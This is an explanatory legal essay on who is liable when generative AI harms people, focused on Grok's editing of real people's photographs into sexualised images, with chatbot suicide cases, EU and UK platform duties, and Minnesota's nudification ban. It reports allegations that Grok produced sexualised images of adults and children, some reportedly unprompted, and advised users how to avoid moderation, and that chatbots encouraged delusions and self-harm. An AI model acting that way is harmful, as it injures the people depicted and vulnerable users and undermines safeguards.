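Product liability depends more on the product than on how carefully the company behaved. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. California makes it easier for claimants to win. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Bystanders can often sue too, so the woman might have a claim even though she never used the image model. The alternative design in her case would be a system that refuses to put identifiable people into revealing clothes.

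A plaintiff suing under product liability law would first have to persuade a court that the AI system is a product. American courts have usually excluded ideas and information from product liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), for example, two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product.

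The best-known attempt to apply product liability to a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised dependence. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence, product liability and deceptive practices. Conway treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned design defects, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not insofar as they concerned ideas or expression in the app.

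Under that approach, the woman should focus her complaint on the missing filter and the one-click editing of strangers' photographs more than on the picture itself. It isn't clear how well this distinction between design and expression works in practice. A filter is part of the design, but its purpose is to control what the system expresses, and a lawyer could blame almost any bad output on a missing safeguard.

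*Garcia* will not resolve this question. Judge Conway decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, make similar claims about ChatGPT. They sued in August 2025 for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other things. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms and got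 around its protections. Both accounts are pleadings, which a court would have to test against the evidence.

The flags could matter a great deal, because companies usually argue that nobody there knew about the particular output. If the parents' account is right, OpenAI's software had detected the danger while there was still time to act. A court would have to decide whether a classifier's result counts as the company's knowledge. Even if it doesn't, a company that can detect a danger but has no plan for responding may well have been careless.

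A claim for failure to warn suits the Raines better than the woman at the wedding. They can argue that they would have supervised their son differently if OpenAI had told them about the risks. A warning to the stranger would have been useless, because he wanted the picture. X could have warned the woman that anyone might use Grok to alter her photographs, and she might then have posted fewer. But X had no comparable way to warn someone who had no account and whose photograph was posted by a friend.

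### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

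Because the manufacturer usually holds the evidence, the directive also lets the court order it to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this type of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

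For an image system, useful evidence would include test results, complaints and records of what the filters refused. But a company that never measured its failures, as seems true of xAI's standalone app, may have little to disclose. It is unclear whether a court could presume a defect for that reason alone.

The directive is more favourable to the victim than Californian negligence law when a stranger contributed to the harm. A third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim, although the manufacturer may try to recover money from that person afterwards. If a European court found the image system defective and awarded the woman the same $120,000, she could collect all of it from the provider.

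Her type of injury is a greater obstacle. The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so her depression could qualify, but an invasion of privacy alone doesn't create liability. A woman who was humiliated and angry but not ill would have to rely on other law. The directive's preamble also excludes information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product. Providers will presumably argue that a picture is information, and claimants will answer, as Garcia did, that the defect is in the system that made it.

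### Why the states chose consumer protection law

The state lawsuits over Grok focus on what the companies told the public. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two subsidiaries that formerly used the xAI name. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and deliberately concealed risks. Oregon makes similar allegations and adds that the companies failed to disclose significant known defects. It also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice.

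Virginia's most specific allegation of deception concerns X's January statements about restricting Grok's edits. The state says users could still sexualise pictures of real people in the standalone app and on the website, according to AsiaOne. This claim is consistent with press reports from the time but not with xAI's account to the Canadian Commissioner. Virginia also says that its investigators found inconsistent moderation and that Grok advised users how to avoid triggering it, Claims Journal reports. The state also quotes Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

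On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies, also under state consumer protection law (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The complaint alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised pictures of adults and children in the state, that the company marketed Grok as a tool that would make "spicy" content, and that managers dismissed warnings. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports a further allegation that some of the warnings concerned material Grok produced unprompted. If New Mexico could prove this, the argument that users alone were to blame would not cover those outputs. No court has made findings in the three cases.

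The wedding picture shows why this kind of claim appeals to attorneys general. If X falsely told users that it had blocked such edits, X itself made the false statement, and the stranger's crime doesn't excuse it. A claim about the company's own promises also largely avoids the dispute over Section 230. The state can typically seek penalties and a court order without proving that a particular filter would have prevented a particular woman's depression, and it doesn't need a new AI statute. Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones told Reuters that state attorneys general had "stepped into the breach" because the federal government had done little.

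Deception claims may not protect everyone harmed by an output, though. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) describes the suit as seeking justice for the millions of Virginians who have accounts on X and were misled about the safety of their data and images. That description covers the woman at the wedding if she uses X and relied on its assurances, but it fits a child without an account less well. A company that promised nothing would also be hard to sue for deception, and punishing only false promises might lead companies to promise less. Oregon's unconscionability claim is therefore important, because it could succeed even if every statement about Grok had been true. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed earlier in the year under a local consumer protection ordinance, combines the two approaches, alleging that the companies' stated rules are deceptive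 and Grok's design is unfair.

The size of any penalty will depend on how the courts count violations. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, New Mexico $5,000 and Oregon $25,000. Popular AI notes that Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. Ten violations would then cost at most $250,000, a trivial amount for SpaceX, but counting every affected consumer could produce an enormous sum. New Mexico has already won large amounts from Meta. KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026) reports that in August a judge ordered the company to pay $567 million, on top of $375 million in penalties earlier in the year. All three states also want the companies to give up gains tied to the violations, which would matter if, as Virginia alleges, the January paywall "simply made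 that generation profitable."

Attorneys general are applying the same idea to text. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." These claims, too, are unproven. A deception claim may be easier to extend from pictures to conversations than a claim based on a list of forbidden outputs, since many of the harmful sentences would have been lawful.

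The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has comparable powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The woman at the wedding could hardly have avoided her injury except by keeping images of her face off the internet.

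In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A company can receive such demands without having broken the law. But they suggest that federal officials think existing law applies when a company's systems don't match what it says about its safeguards.

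### Criminal complicity

Complicity usually requires a guiltier state of mind than the other grounds. Under American federal law, a person who aids a crime is generally an accomplice only if they intend to help it succeed, so a provider that was merely careless about the wedding picture would not be one. German law sets a lower threshold, under which recognising a crime as a real possibility and accepting it can be enough. Lawyers call this conditional intent.

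*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines how this would apply to CSAM that a user makes with a generative model. Computer scientists wrote a basic scenario and varied the facts about the model and its release. Two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed each version separately, then met to resolve their disagreements.

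In the basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM with it. The user is the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model might be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted with intent, because negligence isn't enough for this offence. A company can't be a defendant under German criminal law, so prosecutors would have to charge an individual, such as its legal representative.

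| Fact about the model or its release | Effect on the provider's position |
| --- | --- |
| State-of-the-art moderation when the user gets access | Aiding is unlikely if the remaining risk is tolerable |
| Missing or outdated moderation | May show that the provider consciously accepted the risk |
| Nudity as a stated purpose | Helps to prove intent |
| Terms of use that forbid CSAM | No protection, and may show that the provider foresaw the risk |
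| Modification by another company | Liability shifts mainly to whoever modified the model last |
| Hosting by the provider | The provider may learn of misuse, and its moderation must be current at every request |
| Storage of users' images | No liability for storage until the provider knows of illegal material, after which it must act promptly |
| Knowingly letting users share the material | May amount to aiding its distribution |
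| Knowingly selling the material with users' data | May make the provider a main offender |
| Servers outside Germany | No protection |

A general-purpose model carried no less legal risk than one meant for pictures of people, unless the stated purpose included nudity. Technical expertise could count against a provider, because an expert can't easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. The EU's AI Act may have a similar effect because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and monitor risks. A provider that identifies the risk of CSAM and does nothing has created evidence against itself.

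The point about terms of use is less convincing. Nearly every responsible provider forbids CSAM, so a ban shows little more than that the company knows what the rest of the industry knows. A ban is stronger evidence if the company did nothing to enforce it. Under this analysis, X's statement that offenders were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" wouldn't help the company much, but its claim that they had to defeat real safeguards could help a great deal.

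Suppose the wedding photograph showed the woman's 12-year-old daughter, and the result met the German definition of CSAM. It would help a prosecutor if the provider hosted the model, advertised a "spicy" mode and posted the picture from its own account. The case would then depend heavily on how good the moderation was that day and on what a particular executive knew and accepted. The executive's knowledge and acceptance are often hard to prove in a large company. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues do not assess Grok, and their findings about CSAM don't automatically apply to pictures of adults, which involve different offences.

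Their analysis is also untested. Other German lawyers might disagree with it, and the researchers knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider. In France, prosecutors searched X's offices in February 2026 as part of an investigation that includes suspected complicity in the possession and distribution of CSAM, but a search does not establish guilt. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recall that in 1998, when the internet was new, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but legislation did not clarify German internet providers' legal position until 2007.

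## What a platform owes when the model is built into it

EU and British laws on online platforms require a company to work out how people might misuse its service and to reduce those risks, sometimes before it launches a new feature. These duties depend much less on anyone's state of mind than a complicity charge against a provider, for which a prosecutor has to prove what a particular executive knew and accepted. Legislators wrote the platform laws for services on which people share content with one another, so they apply to a generative model mainly through the platform that contains it.

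Building Grok into X made the model more dangerous to the people in the pictures. With a separate image app, the stranger who wants to undress the woman at the wedding would have had to save her photograph, upload it, download the result and find somewhere to publish it where people who know her would look. On X, he only had to type a reply. The platform supplied the photograph, its sister company's model edited it, and the result appeared under the woman's post, where her followers could see it.

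Integration also gives the company more information. A standalone app receives an image file and usually can't tell where it came from. X knows which account posted a photograph and which account wants to change it, so it could have told that the stranger wasn't the woman. That would have been a useful warning sign because users mostly summoned Grok under other people's posts, as Bouchaud found. It wouldn't have proved that she objected, and people also post pictures of others. X could also have turned off editing in replies without changing the model.

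The law that applies to a picture depends on where the user asked for it.

| Where the user asks | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The @Grok account, in a public thread | X must assess and reduce the risks | X must protect users from illegal images |
| The Grok chatbot inside X | The same, if it is part of X or a "related system" | X's duties cover outputs that users can share with one another |
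| The standalone app or website | X has duties only if this is a "related system" | Mostly outside the Act |

Platform duties are easiest to apply to the reply account. xAI's remark that @Grok is like any other user account wouldn't help X, because these duties exist to deal with what accounts post. The standalone service is the hardest case, but it was never fully separate from X. X's "Edit Image" button sent users there and let them post the result back to X.

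### The EU's risk duties

The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates these as very large online platforms, and it designated X as one in April 2023.

Article 34 requires such a platform to identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its service and related systems, or from the way people use the service. It lists four groups of risks:

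- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The Grok images plausibly belong in every group except the third. For each risk, the platform has to consider how severe and probable it is, and how features such as content moderation and post ranking affect it.

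A platform must make this assessment once a year, and also before it introduces a function that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The second deadline matters more for Grok, because the worst of the surge lasted about two weeks and could have fallen between two annual assessments. But it isn't obvious whether the critical change was the start of public editing in the spring of 2025, the better image model in July or the button in December. X might say that no single step was critical. If the Commission accepted that, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature before launch by releasing it in small pieces.

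Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the platform has found. Its examples include redesigning a feature, changing the terms of service, improving moderation, testing algorithms, and marking realistic generated images. Under Article 37, the platform must also pay for an independent audit every year. To prove a breach of these articles, the Commission would have to show that X's assessment or measures were inadequate, and one illegal picture on X would not be enough to show that.

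### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle examined the three annual reports X has produced under these rules for a forthcoming study, and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. The omission is most serious in the third. The first report was due in August 2023, before xAI had released Grok, and the second was due at about the time Grok first offered images. By the summer of 2025, when the third was due, the @Grok account had been editing photographs in public for months, and it is hard to see how a diligent assessment could have left this out.

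The reports also took a narrow view of protecting minors. According to Vergnolle, they dealt mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform, which does little for a child whose photograph an adult has posted. One report described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its dissemination as a "low risk item," on the grounds that X's controls were managing the risk. X may have meant the risk remaining after those controls, but it couldn't know how well they worked on images generated by Grok if it had never assessed Grok.

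X could defend the omission by saying that Grok is another company's product. The Digital Services Act doesn't define "related systems," and Article 34 gives only algorithmic systems as an example. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only the systems that run the platform, such as the software that ranks posts. Vergnolle disagrees, after examining the legal and technical links between the two companies' products. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system. In both cases X should have assessed it.

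This seems right for the reply account and the chatbot inside X. Ownership can't be decisive, because a platform that bought its moderation software from a contractor would still have to consider what happens when that software fails. The argument is weaker for the standalone app, which people can use without posting anything to X. Vergnolle wants the Commission to stop platforms from leaving out integrated services at will, but the phrase also needs an outer limit, or it would cover every website that X links to. One workable test would be whether the platform's design sends users' material to the other system and brings the results back. The "Edit Image" button did both, so this test would have covered Grok's website in December 2025.

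Vergnolle also criticises X's measures. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had, by one estimate, 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. Article 35 doesn't set a minimum number of staff, but X would have to explain how so few people could have tested each new image feature and responded to complaints about it.

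### The Commission's investigation

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to well-being. It is also examining whether X sent it a special report on the functions with "a critical impact on X's risk profile" before deploying them. The second question may be easier to answer, since X either sent such a report in time or didn't, although X and the Commission could still disagree about which functions needed one.

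On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation into the recommender systems that choose which posts people see on X. The investigation now also covers the effects of Grok's recommendation system (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). This matters because a recommender can show a picture to many people who never opened the thread where @Grok posted it.

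Bellissens adds that the Commission may impose measures on X before a final decision if the platform doesn't make significant changes, or accept commitments from X if it does. The restrictions X announced in January could therefore influence the result, but they can't replace an assessment that X should have made before launch.

The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026, and Vergnolle mentions no preliminary findings. That day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which give some idea of what it considers inadequate. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, and paid too little attention to specific tactics, such as AI-generated images of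 public figures appearing to endorse an investment. The risk had stayed largely the same over Meta's first four annual reports, yet the company had not put in place adequate measures to detect fake accounts or let users report the advertisements.

X's position looks worse than Meta's in one respect, because its reports omitted Grok entirely, whereas Meta had at least identified the risk of scams. But X announced restrictions within three weeks of introducing the button, while Meta had years to learn from a persistent problem. The Commission will have to decide how much credit X deserves for acting quickly when it might have prevented the damage by assessing the risk first.

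The findings against Meta came about two years and seven months after the Commission opened that case. At the same pace, the Commission would reach preliminary findings on Grok in the late summer of 2028. X could then inspect the file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide annual turnover of X's provider. The Grok case is narrower and might move faster, but a woman whose picture appeared in January 2026 could still wait years to learn whether X had broken the law.

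### What Ofcom is investigating

British law starts from a similar idea but covers far more services. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the Act applies to search services and to services that have links to the UK and let users share content. These services must reduce the risk that people use them for illegal activity, and must have systems for removing illegal content. They must also act proactively against a list of "priority offences," including CSAM and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

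Ofcom is investigating whether X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X in Britain, properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate measures to keep people from encountering priority illegal content, and swiftly removed such content once it knew about it. The Act also requires a new assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation, much as EU law does. These duties took effect in mid-March 2025, the same month the @Grok account began to make pictures. X may not have had to reassess its risks for that launch, but the duties were in force when editing began and when the button appeared.

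Grok came under the UK Online Safety Act because it is built into X. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes Ofcom's guidance that a chatbot is a user-to-user service if users can share its outputs with other users. This applies whether the chatbot is the whole service or one feature of a social network. The law also treats a generated picture that users share the same way as one made by hand.

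However, the investigation concerns the sharing of the pictures, not their creation. Simmons & Simmons point out that the offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent was neither in force nor on the list of priority offences in early January. It came into force on 6 February and also covers asking for such an image. The stranger who in December asked Grok to undress the woman might therefore have committed an offence only when the picture appeared in the thread.

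When Ofcom last updated the case, on 14 October 2026, it had not issued a provisional decision but had narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had also been examining how X keeps children away from pornography, and had found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, still access some age-restricted material. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making any findings. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

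Ofcom said it was still gathering evidence and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding. The largest fine it could then impose is a tenth of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more. If a very serious breach continues, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with the service, or to make internet providers block it.

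Meanwhile, Ofcom has been tightening what it expects of every platform. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading. These measures deal with distribution, so they would do little about a picture that never leaves a private chat.

### Why the standalone app fell outside the Act

In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it wasn't investigating xAI over illegal images. The Online Safety Act doesn't regulate a chatbot at all if three things are true:

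- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- the chatbot doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer them;
- it can't generate pornography.

A chatbot that fails one of these conditions is in scope, but the Act still may not cover everything it produces. If it searches the web, for example, the illegal content duties apply to what people encounter in or through the search results, but not to a picture its image model makes without searching. The Act covers such a picture only if users can share it with other users of the chatbot or if it is pornographic. For pornography, the provider must check that users are adults. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate whether the standalone Grok created illegal images, although it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

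Oddly, a provider might have to keep children from using an app to make pornography under these rules, yet have no duty under the same Act to stop an adult from using it to make abuse images of children. The adult would be committing a crime, but Ofcom could not require the provider to make that crime harder. Ofcom's statement also does not discuss the links that let users share the app's outputs with other people, so it is unclear how Ofcom treated them.

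British data protection law was less restricted. It applied because Grok processed a real person's photograph, wherever the user uploaded it. On the day of Ofcom's update, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

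The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers the power to close the gap, but they have not yet used it. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation, which closes on 26 January 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to extend the law. They propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their systems are to generate illegal material and take steps to reduce that risk, and would face the same maximum fines as platforms. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027.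 Until those regulations take effect, the standalone Grok remains outside the illegal-content duties.

### The Commission's new power over embedded systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they are built into a platform. National authorities ordinarily enforce most of its rules on these systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive power to enforce the Act against the provider of any system integrated into a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office has the same power, with some exceptions, where one company or corporate group makes both a system and the general-purpose model behind it.

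Grok on X meets both descriptions. The standalone app meets the second because xAI makes both the app and the model, so the AI Office can supervise all three ways of reaching Grok. The rule about platforms matters more when a platform uses an unrelated company's technology. If X offered such a company's image system, two authorities would share responsibility for it. The AI Office would supervise the company, and a national authority would supervise X as the deployer, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers deployers only when they belong to the provider's group.

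The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, and order a company to keep relevant records, give it access to an AI system, and explain how the system works. It can also appoint outside experts. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. It may accept binding commitments or impose fines. It may also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that doesn't comply.

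These powers cover only what the AI Act requires, and the Act contains no general duty to prevent illegal outputs. Its most relevant rule for Grok, a ban on certain image systems, took effect in early December 2026. The pictures from the previous winter therefore still fall mainly under the Digital Services Act.

Under the amendment's preamble, the "first point of entry" for systems inside very large platforms is the platform's own risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act. This avoids duplicate work for companies, but it relies on the platform to include the system in its assessment. Going by Vergnolle's account, X's reports would have given the AI Office nothing on Grok to start from. The preamble does preserve the AI Office's power to investigate afterwards.

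The preamble also allows officials to use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave the Commission internal tests of Grok's filters in the case that began in January, the AI Office would generally have to ask for those tests again. It can do that, so the rule is more likely to cause delay than to keep the evidence hidden. The authorities must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate.

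### Whether integration is the right test

The British government concedes that "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place." Child abuse images are the clearest example. Creating or possessing them is illegal even if nobody else sees them, and the Internet Watch Foundation has reported that people made such images with the standalone Grok app. A rule for this material that depends on whether the model is attached to a social network is hard to defend.

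A rule based on integration also rewards a company for separating its products. X could remove Grok from its menus, leave a link to the app, and ask users to upload the photographs themselves. This would help by making abuse less convenient, but a determined user could still make the same picture and post it on X or send it to the woman's employer. The company whose model made the picture would have fewer duties than before.

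Harmful text can be less dangerous when the model is built into a public platform. When a chatbot encourages a lonely user to think about suicide, the danger is partly that nobody else is there. If the same exchange happened in a public thread, a friend might see it and intervene. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport observes that private conversations, which can last for hours, are harder for parents and regulators to see.

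Still, integration is a good reason to require more of X than of a standalone app, though not a reason to exempt the app altogether. Integration put the woman's photograph one click away from the editing tool and put the result in front of people she knew. It also gave X information and controls that the maker of a separate app doesn't have. X could, for example, be required to check whether the person asking for an edit posted the original photograph.

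The duties in EU law depend on a platform's size as well as on integration. A forum with one million European users and a built-in undressing tool has no duties under Articles 34 and 35, although it could do serious harm at a single school. Legislators had a practical reason for the threshold, because annual assessments and independent audits might bankrupt a small forum. A duty to test an image feature before launch would cost much less. The number of people the feature puts at risk depends partly on whose photographs its users have, and not only on the number of users.

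Dividing the duty according to what each company does would be more principled. The company that runs the model would have to deal with the risk of producing illegal material, wherever the request came from. A platform that builds the model into its service would have further duties for the photographs it supplies, how easy it makes editing them, and the audience it provides. In the wedding case, xAI would owe the first duty for all three ways of reaching Grok. X would owe the further duties for the reply account and the chatbot inside X, and for the website when X's own button sent people there. The British proposals move in this direction, and the EU partly has such a division already, since its ban on certain image systems applies whether or not they are built into a platform.

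The division has a drawback, because outsiders can't see what a model produces in a private chat. Ofcom or a campaign group can look at what @Grok posts in public, but a provider can usually find illegal outputs in a one-to-one conversation only by having software inspect it. The same software would also process people's medical questions and unfinished novels. The new British rules will have to specify how much of this inspection a provider must do, and whether a human may ever read what the software flags.

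## Whether a government may impose the duty at all

A government can decide how much checking a provider must do only if it has the power to require any. In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. xAI has used it to challenge a Minnesota law, House File 1606, the first in the country to ban AI tools that undress people in pictures. European law also protects expression but weighs it against the rights of the person depicted, and the EU has defended its own ban on this basis.

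### What House File 1606 forbids

House File 1606 forbids website operators, software developers and other providers from letting people use their tools to "nudify" a picture. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the two-part definition. The new image must show "an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable individual, and it must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual. Minnesota's law on sexual offences lists the intimate parts, which include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

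That list makes the law broad. If the woman at the wedding wore a long dress, a picture of her in an ordinary bikini would probably count, because it would show her inner thighs, which the dress covered. The law has no exception for people who consent, but it exempts services that depend on a human creator's "individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment," so it generally doesn't cover Photoshop.

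A provider can owe a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages. If every picture counts as a violation, twenty pictures could lead to penalties of up to $10 million.

Minnesota already had a law on deepfakes, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. House File 1606 applies earlier, when someone makes the picture. Three women supported the bill before a legislative committee in February 2026. A man they knew and trusted had made sexual pictures of them and dozens of other women. One of the three, Megan Hurley, said she missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to notify the others. The legislature passed the bill by 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 7 May.

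### Whether generated pictures are speech

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*, quotes the company's description of the law as an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech." In outline, xAI's argument is that pictures are speech, and so is making them. A law that forbids pictures because of what they show depends on their content. Courts uphold such a law only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. House File 1606 restricts much more than it needs to, so it is invalid.

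American law clearly protects most pictures people make themselves, and the Supreme Court extended the same protection to video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). A state also cannot avoid the First Amendment by targeting the materials used to produce speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which xAI cites, the Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.

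Minnesota replies that xAI isn't the one speaking. The company's own complaint describes Grok's outputs as "images and videos that users create," so in the state's view xAI only supplies a tool, which is conduct rather than speech. The state relies partly on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a ban on selling tools that break copyright locks. The judges compared such sales to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. At an early stage of *Garcia*, Judge Conway was unwilling to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

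The comparison with lock picks isn't very close. A lock pick gives access to books that already exist, whereas an image model makes the picture, and Minnesota's definition depends on what that picture shows. The state's reply would be more convincing for a rule about a feature, such as one-click editing of strangers' photographs, because a legislature could write that rule without mentioning what the resulting picture shows.

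The two sides have swapped positions. When victims sue, xAI blames the users, and Musk's defenders have compared Grok to a pen. In this case Minnesota makes something like the pen comparison, and xAI needs the pictures to be expression that it is entitled to defend. xAI isn't necessarily contradicting itself, because a business can sometimes assert its customers' rights, as the Supreme Court allowed booksellers to do in *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988). Minnesota says xAI can't do this for users who want to undress people in pictures, since its own terms forbid it. That seems right about the stranger at the wedding, but less so about a user who wants to mock a politician. If xAI claimed the pictures as its own expression, victims would quote that claim in their lawsuits.

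### Speech without protection

Generated pictures may be speech, but the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech. The Supreme Court has excluded obscenity (*Miller v. California*, 1973) and sexual images made with real children (*New York v. Ferber*, 1982). Minnesota argues that its law is plainly valid whenever Grok makes either kind of picture. It argues the same for "revenge porn", meaning sexual images shared without the subject's consent.

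The state is probably right about the result, but its account of the law is too simple. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects sexual images of children who don't exist, unless the images are obscene. This matters little for House File 1606, which covers only identifiable people. But a picture that puts a real child's face on an adult's body is harder to classify, since nobody abused the child to make it. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld a conviction for such a picture because the federal law passed the strictest constitutional test, not because the picture fell outside the First Amendment.

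Minnesota's authority on revenge porn, *State v. Casillas* (2020), has the same feature. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's revenge porn law under the strictest test. That law punished only people who intentionally shared a private sexual image when they knew, or should have known, that the subject didn't consent. It also had exceptions, including one for matters of public interest. *Casillas* helps Minnesota by showing that a law on sexual images can survive, but House File 1606 has few of the limits that helped the revenge porn law survive.

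### Whether the law depends on content

A law is usually content-based if an official has to look at what a work says or shows to decide whether it is legal. House File 1606 seems to be content-based, because the provider may generate a picture of the woman in her dress but not in a bikini, and the two pictures differ only in what they show.

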